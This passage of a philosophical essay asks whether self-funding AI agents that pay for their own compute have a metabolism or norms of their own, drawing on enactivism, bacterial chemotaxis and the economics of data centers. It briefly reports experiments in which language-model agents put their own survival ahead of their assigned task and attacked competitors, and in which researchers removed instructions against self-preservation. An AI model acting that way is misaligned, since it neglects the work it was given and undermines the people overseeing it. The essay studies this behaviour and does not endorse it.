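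Processual fragility concerns how processes depend on one another. In the Game of Life's glider, each birth requires exactly three live neighbors, which earlier births and survivals must provide. If one of those neighbors is missing, the birth doesn't happen. This is the closest match to an agent that isn't paid and can't cover its compute bill, since its inference, work and earning all stop together. But the agent's inference and work depend on its earning only because the provider charges for compute, and they could continue without earnings if the provider waived the bill.

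Thermodynamic fragility is a material system's tendency to run down when its energy supply stops. The Game of Life has no energy, so a glider can show this only by analogy. A live square left on its own dies at the next step, which is perhaps the nearest equivalent. An agent that has run out of money doesn't show thermodynamic fragility in its own right. The provider's chips need constant power, but they still have it after the agent's money is gone, and the provider uses them to serve someone else.

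The hardwired features make up much more of an agent than of a glider. The weights, the provider's machines, the prices and the halt rule are in place before the agent does anything, and it maintains none of them. Its memory files, balance and reputation with customers emerge from its activity. The balance and reputation need upkeep, as they would for any business, but the files mostly don't, unlike some other things that exist only in software. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examines grids in which small neural networks update the squares and together grow and hold a shape. Constant small changes maintain the shape, and when the experimenters suppressed them, it became worse at recovering from damage.

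A supporter of Automaton could still point out that a live square in the Game of Life dies because of a rule, just as an agent does. If a rule can be the physics of the glider's world, Conway Research may be justified in calling running out of money physics too. The provider's billing policy resembles a law of nature in one respect, since it applies to every customer without mentioning this agent.

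The two cases differ in how much else each rule does. No rule in the Game of Life is specific to gliders, and the rule that kills squares also lets the glider exist. If live squares never died, the glider couldn't clear the squares behind it and would become a spreading patch of live squares. Cells are similar because the warmth and water that let enzymes work also slowly break those enzymes down, so no one could remove the danger and keep the cell running. With an agent, someone could delete the halt rule and cancel the bill, and the rest of the agent would work as before.

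## Does the threat of running out of money give the agent norms of its own?

A norm is a standard by which things can go well or badly. A thermostat's norm is its set temperature, but that standard belongs to whoever set it, and the thermostat is no worse off when the room is cold. Food, however, is good for a hungry animal whether or not anyone else cares. When a self-funding agent cuts its spending as its balance falls, the low balance might be bad for the agent in the way hunger is bad for the animal, or it might just be below a threshold that someone chose.

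### How self-production leads to sense-making

Evan Thompson's account of life in *Mind in Life* (2007) starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell that makes its own membrane separates itself from an outside that can help or harm it. According to Thompson, this gives the cell an internal purpose, which is to keep producing itself. No designer has to assign this purpose, because the cell exists only by carrying it out.

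Self-production alone gives only an all-or-nothing norm, though, with no degrees of better or worse. Di Paolo argued this in a 2005 paper, "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency", using the example of an organism falling from a cliff. The organism is still producing itself as it falls, so if self-production is the only standard, nothing is wrong until it hits the ground. Di Paolo concluded that we also need adaptivity, a system's ability to register whether its conditions are getting better or worse for its survival and to regulate itself accordingly.

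In *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), Thompson accepts the correction and supports it with an example from chemistry. Chemists have made tiny bubbles, called vesicles, that produce their own membrane and repair tears in it. The vesicles are autopoietic in a minimal sense, but they have no metabolism inside and can't adjust to their surroundings. A bacterium can adjust because it detects, as it swims, whether the concentration of a food such as sucrose is rising or falling. It keeps going if the concentration is rising and tumbles into a random new direction if it is falling, and in this way it can travel a long distance toward food.

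Sense-making is Thompson's term for behavior guided by what matters to the system's own continued existence, according to norms the system itself brings about. Sucrose is food because of what a bacterium does with it, not because of anything in the molecule's structure. Thompson summarizes the account as "living is sense-making in precarious conditions", and offers this as a way of describing life, not as a definition.

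Di Paolo and Thompson add that abstract problem-solving presupposes sense-making. Language models raise a difficulty for this claim because they solve abstract problems, yet nobody has shown that anything matters to them. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, either language models make sense of the world without a living body, or a system can use language competently without sense-making. While the second possibility remains open, an agent's eloquence about its own survival is weak evidence that it has norms.

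### Agents that save, wait and change strategy

A halt rule by itself works like Di Paolo's cliff. An agent can run as well with one cent above the limit as with $1,000, and it stops at the limit. But most self-funding agents respond to a falling balance before it reaches the limit.

*OpenLife* reports that as its agents' budgets fell and their mass posting drew little response, they shifted from producing lots of text to writing things only they could write, and from broadcasting to building relationships. From the outside this looks a lot like adaptivity, since the agents registered that their situation was getting worse and changed their behavior before the money ran out.

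Masumori and colleagues conclude that the budget "makes persistence normative". Every model call brings the agent closer to stopping, so anything it does can be good or bad for its continued existence. They contrast this with coding assistants, which pursue tasks that people define and evaluate. In their design, the model evaluates the outcomes of its actions in words rather than with a numerical reward, because the researchers thought a single score would bring back a fixed objective. In an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, language-model agents facing scarcity sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors.

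The agents' instructions changed during the experiment, which again makes the results hard to interpret. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and told it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed "Assistant" to "Self" and "User" to "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read. Unprompted messages became much more frequent afterward.

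The budget had been in force since the beginning, so its existence can't explain the change. Unprompted activity is also a poor measure of concern for survival. The agent uro has composed more than a thousand pieces of music, which is hard to see as an attempt to save money. Animals play too, so this doesn't count against the agents, but it means that a busy agent isn't necessarily trying to stay solvent.

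Instructions and convictions can change what people do about food as well. A hunger striker refuses to eat, but their body keeps breaking itself down, and food would still be good for it. If an agent obeyed an instruction to ignore its balance, the only remaining problem would be that its run was going to stop. OpenLife and Suzuki appear to disagree about whether that is bad for the agent or only for whoever wanted it to keep running.

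### Producing what the norm protects

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki starts from three conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must be an individual, actively regulate its interactions with its environment, and act according to norms. Suzuki thinks a secret cryptographic key can make a program an individual in a limited sense, because others can identify it and follow its history. But Suzuki writes that an intrinsic norm would require the agent to "produce the organisation whose viability sets the norm", and that a halt condition wired in from outside doesn't meet this requirement.

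A shortage of sugar is bad for a yeast cell because it threatens the enzymes and membrane that the cell is making. Suzuki's agent doesn't make anything that a shortage of money threatens, since it produced neither its own weights nor the program that halts it.

Suzuki also built a version of the agent with internal "drives", and it illustrates how far a designed norm can be from survival. The drives are four numbers, for energy, temperature, novelty and reserve, and each has a target. The software measures how far the agent is from its targets as

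$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (x_i - s_i)^2$$

where x is the current level of a drive and s is its target. The targets are 1.0 for energy, 0.5 for temperature and novelty, and 0.7 for reserve. When F reaches 0.4, the agent "sleeps" for a cycle, which returns reserve to its target and halves the gaps for temperature and novelty. Suppose reserve has fallen to 0.2, temperature has risen to 0.9, and the other two are on target. Then F is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the agent sleeps. Afterward reserve is back at 0.7, temperature is 0.7, and F is only 0.04.

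This formula doesn't include the agent's account balance, because the "energy" is a software variable, not money. By this measure, an agent could be perfectly content one step before its money ran out. Suzuki suggests using the account balance as the energy level in future. That would be a real improvement, because the agent's behavior would then depend on its solvency. But the designer would still choose the target, and the agent still wouldn't make what its money protects.

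Suzuki and the OpenLife researchers may partly be using "normative" differently. If it means only that what an agent does affects whether it keeps running, OpenLife's budget plainly qualifies, and so does a shop's. But *OpenLife* also describes an autonomous agent as one that generates norms from the conditions of its own persistence, and in this experiment the researchers wrote those conditions and rewrote them in May, when they introduced the allowance. By contrast, a goldfish's keeper can make sure it never goes hungry, but can't decide that starvation is no longer bad for it. Suzuki's position seems right on this point.

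### Bacteria that ignore useless food

Research on chemotaxis, the movement of cells toward some chemicals and away from others, suggests a way to test what an agent's behavior depends on. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively. He concluded that metabolizing a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it. Most researchers then treated chemotaxis as dependent on the cell's sensors and motors and unaffected by whether the cell was well fed.

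Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, collect evidence that this isn't true of all bacteria. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemicals that resemble food but that the cell can't metabolize don't attract it. If experimenters block the metabolism of one food, the cell is no longer attracted to that food but still moves toward others. When another usable food is already present, the cell stops moving toward any of the attractants tested. Di Paolo and Thompson note that in some species the chemicals that resemble food excite the cell's sensors just as food does, but don't attract the cell.

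Even Adler's findings may have exceptions. He found that glycerol, which *E. coli* readily metabolizes, didn't attract the bacteria, but later researchers observed attraction at similar concentrations.

Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria with no sensors to see how little machinery such behavior needs. Each cell had a simple metabolism that turned energy and raw material into a catalyst. The catalyst helped make more of itself, but some of it was always breaking down. The more catalyst a cell had, the more often it tumbled. A well-fed cell therefore tumbled so often that it stayed in place, while a hungry one swam off and kept wandering.

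The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, and the cells collected where the food was. Another run had two foods in different corners. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that blocked the metabolism of one food, and the cells stopped gathering around that food but kept gathering around the other. The cells also moved away from a poison that they could detect only by its effect on their metabolism.

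The simulation is evidence that such a mechanism could work, but not that any real bacterium uses it. The researchers chose the reaction constants by hand, partly to produce the behavior they were interested in. As Di Paolo and Thompson say of such models in general, a model of an autonomous system isn't itself autonomous.

### A false balance

A parallel test for an agent would separate the balance it sees from its actual ability to keep running. With Automaton, an experimenter could change the credit balance shown to the model without changing the wallet. An agent with $500 would see $2, and another with $2 would see $500.

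The way the software works suggests that the agent with $500 would probably save, while the one with $2 would spend freely until its provider refused a request. If their behavior depended on their actual ability to continue, the first would carry on as usual and the second would economize. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have published a false-balance test on a self-funding agent. However, Inverted Passion's agent with a small token allowance was careful even when no money was at stake.

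A capable agent might look up its wallet on the public ledger, notice that the balance doesn't match the number in its input, and stop trusting that number. No bacterium could match that reasoning, but the agent would still have replaced one reading with another, and the experimenter could falsify the ledger page too. So it helps to compare other interventions.

| Intervention | What bacteria do | What an agent would probably do |
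|---|---|---|
| Supply a useless lookalike | *A. brasilense* isn't attracted to it | Treat the inflated balance as real |
| Make a real resource unusable | *A. brasilense* loses its attraction to that resource alone | Keep earning money it can't spend until it sees an error message |
| Remove the usual means of sensing | *E. coli* without most of its signaling pathway still shows limited chemotaxis | Spend without regard to its balance |

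Egbert and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* may have a more direct connection between food and movement than its usual means of sensing, since fumarate, a product of its metabolism, affects the motor that drives its flagella. An agent that never sees its balance has no comparable connection between its money and its behavior. The model does the same calculation whether the wallet contains $1,000 or $1, unless the balance is included in its input.

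Automaton is a partial exception. Its software checks the account and switches to a cheaper model when credit is low, whatever balance the model has been shown, so this part of the agent would pass the test with a false display. But if the provider waived its fee, the software would still keep an agent with ten cents on the cheaper model, because it chooses the model based on the balance and not on whether the agent can keep running.

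### Sweeteners and other mistakes

Organisms can also be fooled. Saccharin tastes sweet to people but provides no usable energy, and the *E. coli* in Adler's experiments swam toward chemicals they couldn't use. People and *E. coli* both metabolize, so failing a false-balance test can't show that a system has no norms of its own.

Organisms also have a good reason to rely on sensors that can mislead them. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared several ways for a simulated cell to regulate its food supply. The cell died if its metabolism ran down, and burst if it grew too large. One strategy responded only to the amount of food outside the cell, and two others responded only to its metabolism. Each led some cells to die in conditions they could have survived. A fourth strategy, which switched between the two kinds of response, saved more of them. The bacteria *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter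 sphaeroides* appear to use both kinds. So relying on a number doesn't make an agent defective, just as having receptors doesn't make a cell defective.

When a bacterium follows a useless chemical, its metabolism makes this a mistake. The chemical doesn't feed it, its enzymes and membrane keep wearing out, and it has less to replace them with. Following the chemical would be a mistake even if its sensors never detected the problem.

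The agent that saw a balance of $500 when it had $2 was also mistaken, and the mistake ended its run, but this doesn't show that stopping was bad for the agent. A car with a broken fuel gauge also stops unexpectedly, and although this strands the driver, running out of gasoline isn't bad for the car. To show that stopping is bad for the agent, we would need some reason to think the agent is less like the car and more like the bacterium. The false-balance test can't provide one, because it only shows which signals the agent's behavior depends on, while Suzuki's condition concerns what makes a signal matter.

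### Norms that come from evolution

A bacterium needs sucrose because natural selection favored ancestors whose chemistry used it, and selection is a process outside any individual cell. If a halt rule can't give an agent a norm because the rule came from outside, then by the same argument the bacterium seems to have no norms either.

But where a norm came from is separate from what keeps it in force now. The cell's metabolism is a product of evolution, but it is also the reason a poison is bad for the cell today. As Egbert and colleagues point out, a cell guided by its metabolism could avoid a poison that none of its ancestors had encountered. They also imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. Such a cell would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical by itself, without having evolved a sensor for the combination.

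The fact that someone else built an agent is a poor reason to deny that its norms are its own. If chemists built a working cell from scratch, on Thompson's account it would have its own norms as soon as it maintained itself and adapted to its conditions, even though the chemists had chosen every molecule. Someone might likewise build an artificial agent with its own norms. A rule that halts the agent when its money runs out doesn't achieve this, because running out is bad for the agent only as long as other people's software enforces the rule.

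The surroundings also shape an organism's norms during its life. The philosopher Donn Welton argued that sucrose attracts a bacterium as much as the bacterium seeks it out. Thompson agreed, but maintained that the relationship is still asymmetric because a living thing adjusts its own relation to its surroundings, as a bird does when it glides on the wind. Self-funding agents do fairly well by this standard, since they can respond to pressure from prices and customers by choosing when to wake, what to sell and whom to deal with. But Barandiaran and colleagues, as Suzuki reports, held that neither this asymmetry nor norms make much sense without an individual to which they belong, which for Thompson is one that produces itself.

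An agent's model learned from text by people, for whom running out of money is bad, and that text is full of advice about what to do when funds are low. This probably explains much of why an agent saves when it sees a small balance, and it would explain the saving equally well if the balance were false.

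## Does the answer change if the compute provider is counted as part of the agent?

A self-funding agent can't run without its compute provider, but this alone doesn't count against the analogy with metabolism, since a plant can't live without the sun either. Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, makes a similar point about the chemistry that may have come before life. Molecules that speed up one another's production but can't make a container would drift apart in open water, so they need somewhere like a tiny pore in a rock. The molecules don't make the rock, so it isn't part of their network. Bich still counts the network as closed, because a closed system has to produce only some of the conditions for its own existence.

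Perhaps the data center is to the agent what the rock is to the molecules in its pores. But those molecules make one another, whereas the agent's files, code and weights mostly last without doing so. A defender of the comparison with metabolism may therefore prefer to count the agent, the data center and its staff as one self-maintaining whole, in which technicians replace worn-out parts such as failed chips and disks.

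### Life beyond the skin

The water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater, holds a bubble of air against its abdomen with tiny hairs. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more passes in from the water, so the bubble can last a long time. Di Paolo's *Extended Life* (2008) suggests that the bubble is so closely involved in keeping the insect alive that we might call the living system itself extended.

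Di Paolo's essay responds to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind, partly because removing them makes the person perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. Di Paolo objects that this reasoning would count too many things as part of the mind, since people can't do mathematics without oxygen either. Likewise, if the compute provider is part of the agent because the agent stops without it, then so are the power station and the pipeline that supplies the station with gas.

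Di Paolo's own requirement is stricter. An outside process belongs to a system only if the two depend on each other as part of a closed and precarious network. The bubble arguably meets this requirement, because the insect gathers it and holds it in place. But mutual support may not be enough to make a single living thing. Di Paolo mentions bacterial films, and the ways parents shape their children's learning, as cases where a group shows some closure without necessarily being an individual.

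Virgo (2019), in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, defends a more thoroughly extended view, that an organism is a network of processes reaching beyond its body. On this view, the body is biology's solution to the problem of keeping the organism distinct from its surroundings and from other organisms.

This problem is severe for an agent that includes its provider, because thousands of other agents would include the same provider. OpenLife's sami and uro ran on the same version of Claude, so if the provider counts as part of each agent, most of sami would also be most of uro. They differ in their files and histories, but those were already part of each agent without counting the provider.

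### Does the whole have to be a body?

Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems*, reject the extended reading as a misinterpretation of Maturana and Varela. They hold that a living being is a body that produces itself. Villalobos (2019), in *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, explains that a body is a system whose own structure helps keep its components close together. In a living being, the body and the self-production must make each other possible.

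By this standard, the water boatman's bubble is not part of its living body, even though the insect suffocates without it. Losing the bubble doesn't make the insect's tissues drift apart, and moving oxygen doesn't produce anything. Villalobos treats an insulin system that works through a patient's smartphone the same way. The system extends the control of blood sugar outside the body, but not the chemistry that builds the body.

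The agent and its data center don't form a body in this sense. The scaffold may be on a server in one country and the weights on machines in another, and nothing the agent does holds them together. The building was there before the agent and will probably outlast it. Villalobos discusses a similar case, a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions in a test tube. The reactions don't make the glass, so the two together aren't a living being. He rejects Gaia, the idea that the Earth and its life form a single organism, for the same reason. Gravity holds the planet together and would still do so if everything on the surface died.

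In *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, Stapleton (2019) asks why gravity is a different kind of background condition from the air pressure that keeps a human body in one piece. Villalobos replies that every body depends on its surroundings, and that what matters is whether the body's own structure is also necessary. In *Two challenges to the embodied version of the autopoietic theory*, Clavel (2019) objects that the account can't explain the difference between a living being that extends into its environment and one that is merely embedded in it.

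Physical distance between an agent and its compute provider is a weak reason to deny that the agent has a metabolism. A machine that rebuilt itself would still be doing so if its parts were in two buildings. The test tube raises a different problem for counting the provider as part of the agent, because the reactions do nothing to maintain the tube, even though they happen inside it. The equivalent question for an agent is whether its payments maintain the data center.

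### What 17 cents a day pays for

If the provider's upkeep would stop without the agent's payments, the two would support each other, and the wide boundary would have something to enclose. The public agents on build or die spent about 17 cents a day each. Suppose a large data center draws 100 megawatts and pays eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity alone costs

$$100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h per day} \times \$0.08\ \text{per kWh} = \$192{,}000\ \text{per day}$$

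The agent's 17 cents is less than a millionth of this amount, which doesn't include the cost of chips or technicians. The upkeep would continue even if the agent disappeared.

Even an agent that spends much more would cover only a small fraction of the electricity bill. Each agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment used about $133 of inference a day, and it would take more than 1,400 of them to cover the bill. The 27,000 agents on iLands spend an average of 23 cents a day each, for a total of about $6,200, or roughly 3 percent of the bill.

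If every customer stopped paying, the provider would eventually run out of money, stop replacing chips and close, unless investors kept it open. So customers' payments, taken as a single process, enable the upkeep. The upkeep enables inference, inference enables the customers' work, and some of that work earns the money for further payments.

An agent could be a dispensable part of a larger self-maintaining system, just as a liver cell is part of the body even though a person can lose one without noticing. But the cell metabolizes because of the reactions inside it, not because of its place in the liver, and it metabolizes in a laboratory dish too. Membership in a larger system wouldn't give the agent a metabolism of its own, any more than it gives one to a law firm that pays the same provider to summarize contracts.

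The case for counting the compute provider as part of the agent is stronger if the agent is the only customer. Suppose an agent owned its server and paid a technician to replace the fans and disks as they failed. Nobody else would pay for these repairs, so without the agent's earnings the server would break, and then the agent couldn't earn. This is much closer to metabolism than renting inference is, because the agent's earnings replace parts that wear out. A bakery that has to sell enough bread to repair its oven is in the same position, and in both cases other people make and install the parts.

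Another difficulty is that Bich doesn't think two systems become one just by supplying each other. Some microbes live inside other organisms and trade nutrients with them. Each partner provides material for the other's processes, but we don't have to redraw the boundary of either. For Bich, full integration requires each partner to control processes that produce or maintain the other. Soil fungi and plant roots come closer to this, since both help develop and adjust the surface inside the root cells where they exchange nutrients.

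A provider has much more control over an agent than the agent has over the provider. The provider decides which models to offer, how many requests to accept and when to retire a model. The agent can rent a larger server or shut one down, but it cannot influence how the machines are built or repaired.

### Viruses, parasites and people on dialysis

Many living things, and some things that may not count as alive, rely on other organisms' machinery. They differ greatly in what they renew for themselves.

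| System | What it gets from others | What it renews for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Virus particle | Energy, raw materials and protein-making machinery, once it has infected a cell | Nothing between infections |
| *Chlamydia*, a bacterium that grows only inside other cells | Many nutrients and some of its ATP | Its proteins, membranes and DNA |
| Soil fungus living with a plant | Carbon from the plant | Its own cells |
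| Dialysis patient | Filtering of the blood | Nearly all of the body's tissues |
| Self-funding agent | Inference, storage and hardware | Memory files and sometimes code, neither of which wears out with use |

Relying on another organism for energy doesn't rule out having a metabolism. *Chlamydia* takes some of its energy from its host as ready-made ATP, but it uses that ATP to make its own proteins with its own ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble them.

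The virus is more like the agent. Outside a cell, it is an inactive package of instructions, and it needs another organism's machinery to carry them out. The biologist Patrick Forterre has proposed treating the infected cell, which he calls a virocell, as the virus in its living form. Some biologists take this idea seriously, and counting the data center as part of the agent follows the same reasoning.

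Even so, the virus gets more from its host than the agent gets from its provider. An infected cell makes new copies of every part of the virus, including its genes, whereas the provider's chips process the agent's text without changing its weights. The infected cell's chemistry also depends on ribosomes that the cell made before the virus arrived, so it is debatable whether the metabolism belongs to the virus or the cell.

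One organism can also replace part of another's body without either losing its own metabolism. Bich describes a parasitic crustacean, *Cymothoa exigua*, that enters a fish, cuts the blood vessels in its tongue until the tongue falls off, then attaches to the stump and does the tongue's job. The two animals work together as a unit in at least one respect, but each still renews its own tissues.

Dialysis is a more familiar case of dependence on a machine. A person whose kidneys have failed typically spends about four hours on dialysis three times a week, and would usually die within weeks without it. The patient doesn't maintain the machine, and somebody has to pay for the treatment. In these respects, the patient depends on a provider as much as any agent that buys compute.

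But the machine does only one of the body's jobs, and the patient's cells do the rest, so the patient has a metabolism whether or not we count the machine as part of them. For the agent, the answer seems to depend entirely on where we draw the boundary. Very little inside the agent needs renewing if we leave out the compute provider. Including the provider adds a lot that does, but technicians do that work with parts from other companies' factories. If the renewal appears only when we include the technicians, we should probably attribute it to them and their employer rather than to the agent.

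### The firm and the economy

The wide system does contain metabolism, because the technicians metabolize. Villalobos points out that when we say the crew of a lost ship is alive, we mean that each sailor is alive, not that the crew is a single animal. Similarly, the bacteria in EcoBot-II are alive, but they and the robot are not a single organism.

If its staff's biology isn't counted, the data center looks more like a factory than a cell. *Exo-autopoietic bodies* distinguishes systems that produce themselves from systems that produce something else, and gives a car factory as an example of the second because its cars go to market. A data center mainly produces text for customers. Some of that text is used to improve the software that runs the data center, but the chips are made elsewhere.

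The comparison with metabolism suits the company that owns the data center better than the agent that buys computation from it. The company spends its income on new chips, salaries and training new models, and without that spending it would gradually stop functioning. The agent's 17 cents helps a little to pay for replacing the company's parts, but it doesn't replace any of the agent's.

But the provider doesn't make its chips either. The companies that make them depend on suppliers of machinery, silicon and electricity, and all of them depend on customers. If the self-maintaining whole has to include everything that produces its parts, it includes most of the economy.

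The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought the economy did produce itself. In *Die Wirtschaft der Gesellschaft* ("The Economy of Society", 1988), he adapted Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis and described the economy as a system made of payments. People can pay because of earlier payments, and each payment transfers some of the payer's ability to pay to the recipient, who can then pay someone else. A payment is over as soon as someone makes it, so the economy lasts only as long as people keep making new ones.

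This describes a self-funding agent's position fairly well, since its purchases are part of a network whose elements produce more elements of the same kind. But it is hard to call this the agent's metabolism, because the network belongs to the economy and other people's payments continue when the agent runs out of money.

Luhmann's theory also doesn't cover rebuilding chips or software. He placed people and machines in the economy's environment, outside the system of payments, so a technician replacing a disk isn't part of the self-production he described. He didn't think the economy was alive either, because he treated life as a separate kind of autopoiesis. Others have been less careful and counted societies and food webs as forms of life, which *Exo-autopoietic bodies* takes as a sign that the original definition was too abstract.

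### The data center's energy and the agent's

Bekkers and Ciaunica address the wide boundary more directly in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (January 2026). They consider the suggestion that AI has a metabolism because data centers consume energy, and reply that this confuses the support system with the algorithm it runs. They also point out that hardware stays intact without power, whereas an organism decays without metabolism.

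Their point that the hardware has no interest in the AI's survival is weak, because a yeast cell's carbon atoms have no interest in the yeast's survival either. The difference in decay is better evidence, since anyone can observe it.

Their reply also needs some adjustment for an agent that pays for its own compute. They had in mind an AI whose electricity is simply supplied, whereas a self-funding agent helps pay the bill, which gives the program at least some connection to its support system. Someone who deliberately counts the data center as part of the agent isn't confusing the program with its support system, but still has to show that the combined system maintains itself as one thing. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that there is no principled way to decide where an AI ends and the chips, the cluster and the power grid begin. An agent's wallet and files distinguish it from other agents,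 but they support only the narrow boundary, which excludes the data center.

Bekkers and Ciaunica use these points in a much larger argument. They defend "biological idealism", the view that experience is the basic stuff of reality and that a living, self-producing body is what a conscious subject looks like from the outside. They conclude that present AI systems aren't conscious, and that it is permissible to unplug one even if it begs to continue. Most philosophers and scientists who work on consciousness would reject at least the idealism.

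The distinction between the support system and the algorithm doesn't depend on that step. Bekkers and Ciaunica write that whether a system produces and maintains its own boundary is a matter of observable physical organization, not metaphysics. An idealist would therefore still have to find out who replaces the chips. Bekkers and Ciaunica also allow that a silicon system could qualify if it built and maintained itself, and they would then call it a new form of life. Someone who thinks computers could be conscious can accept all of this and still agree that the data center's electricity bill isn't the agent's metabolism.

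## Do these tests ask too much of a machine?

A self-funding agent does badly on the tests that Boden, Jonas, Di Paolo and Thompson suggest, but all four developed their ideas with organisms in mind. Someone who calls a budget a metabolism may think these tests wrongly require a cell's way of staying in existence when there could be others, just as a test for flight that required feathers would wrongly exclude airplanes.

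### Money in the role of metabolism

Functionalism is the view that something is a heart, a memory or a metabolism because of what it does in a larger system, whatever it is made of. If metabolism matters because it keeps a system going, then anything else that keeps a system going should count too, and buying compute with earned money seems to do that for an agent.

*OpenLife* defends a view close to this. It defines lifelike autonomy as acting so as to contribute to one's own continued existence. The definition doesn't mention bodies, parts or decay, and sami met it by selling its book.

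Many things that keep a system going are not much like a metabolism, such as an office's roof or its insurance policy. A functionalist therefore has to specify metabolism's role more exactly. If that role includes rebuilding the parts that perform it, systems made of different materials could still fill it, but buying inference doesn't qualify.

Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini to explain why a role can be open to different materials but not to all of them. Addition is medium-independent because water in tubes can do it as well as electricity in wires, as long as the pattern is right. Seasoning a chicken can be done with rosemary or thyme, but it isn't medium-independent, because strychnine wouldn't work in any pattern.

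Money is close to medium-independent, since coins, ledger entries or marks in a notebook will all work if people accept them and keep count. Replacing a worn-out part depends more on the material, because the new part must have the right physical properties. A functionalist can therefore accept Boden's demand for a self-built body as a description of a role, without requiring the body to contain protein.

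### Whether a falling balance is a kind of decay

Di Paolo and Thompson go further and argue that no functional description can fully capture precariousness. A function is something a part contributes, such as pumping or filtering. They say precariousness is "not a positive property" of this kind, because it means that no part's contribution can last without the rest of the network. If engineers add a countdown to a machine, the countdown is just another part with a function to perform.

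Without revenue, an agent's balance falls steadily, which resembles decay but depends on working billing software. If that software crashes while the provider's service keeps running, the balance stops falling and the agent can run for longer. No fault in a cell would stop its enzymes from decaying, because heat and constant collisions break them down, and a failure of the cell's repair machinery only makes things worse.

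So a falling balance seems to be a model of precariousness rather than a case of it. It is harder to decide whether the argument begs the question. If precariousness is defined as whatever a functional description leaves out, the definition rules out functionalism from the start, and functionalists can fairly object. Di Paolo and Thompson also call precariousness an unavoidable aspect of materiality, but an agent's chips are material too.

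They are more cautious about machines than this suggests. They rule out modeling full autonomy "in traditional computational terms", but suggest that a material system with the right relations among its processes might do it. They write that a computer "does not typically work in this way", which leaves open whether an unusual one could.

The practical test doesn't depend on their view of matter, because a functionalist can also check whether a process stops. The case of the waived fee is enough to reject the comparison without assuming that functionalism is false.

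### Circles and arrows

Another objection is that enactivists attribute too much to organisms. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend Maturana's original theory, in which organisms produce themselves but have no purposes, choices or norms. If they are right, lacking its own norms doesn't distinguish an agent from a bacterium.

Villalobos and Ward agree with Thompson that an organism's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves, so its activity forms a loop that passes through its surroundings. Thompson thinks this loop helps give a bacterium a point of view, from which sucrose is food. Villalobos and Ward reply that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer can start with the senses or with the movement, and nothing in the loop makes either choice correct. They argue that the loop alone therefore can't show that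 the bacterium is directed toward the sucrose.

Thompson can add that a bacterium responds selectively to its surroundings, but so does a candle flame, which keeps burning in oxygen but not in argon. Nobody concludes from this that the flame values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward ask why a loop and selective responses should produce purposes together if neither does so alone.

They also question Thompson's contrast between organisms, which govern themselves, and cash machines, which people control from outside. Maturana holds that the structure of any system determines how it responds to what happens to it. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the recorder plays music because of how it is built. Similarly, a provider's refusal triggers a change in an agent, but the agent's software determines what that change is. In this respect the agent is like a bacterium, but both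 are also like a tape recorder.

The argument is less damaging to Thompson than it first appears, because it concerns only the loop of sensing and moving. Villalobos and Ward explicitly set aside adaptivity and sense-making, and they accept that enactivists might justify talk of norms on other grounds. One such ground is that a swimming bacterium is also rebuilding itself, whereas a flame can respond to oxygen without rebuilding any lasting parts.

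The dispute does little to support the comparison between a budget and a metabolism, because Maturana's theory leaves purposes out of its account of life but still includes self-production.

### Staying within expected states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle might admit more systems, because it describes self-maintenance statistically. Anything that lasts tends to stay within a limited range of states. A goldfish, for instance, is nearly always in water and hardly ever on the carpet. The measure of how unexpected a state is, called surprisal, is

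$$\text{surprisal}(s) = -\ln p(s)$$

where p(s) is the probability of finding the system in state s. Free energy is a quantity that is never lower than surprisal and is easier to calculate, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low.

Suppose an agent has money on 99 days out of 100. Having money then has a surprisal of about 0.01, and being broke about 4.6. An agent that finds work whenever its balance gets low keeps its average surprisal down, as the goldfish does by staying in the bowl, so on this description both are maintaining themselves.

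Nave objects that the description also covers a pendulum returning to rest. Her most useful example is the control center of Britain's National Grid, which keeps the network's voltage at 400 kilovolts by adjusting electricity prices and drawing on reserves, such as a hydroelectric station in Wales that releases water stored near a mountaintop. The center runs on electricity, and its backup generators could power it for only a limited time in a blackout, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But its transistors and copper wires don't fall apart when the power goes off, and the center can resume work when the supply returns.

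A self-funding agent is in almost the same position, except that it has to keep an amount of money, rather than a voltage, within limits. If it fails, it will stop, but stopping does not damage its parts.

Nave thinks the enactive definition is also too permissive. She imagines a robot playing swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tethered to a pole. The ball would slow down and stop without the robot, and the robot wouldn't swing its arm without a passing ball. Because each process depends on the other, they meet the definition of a closed and precarious network. If the robot also adjusted its stroke to the wind, the pair would start to look adaptive. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the robot and ball have goals of their own.

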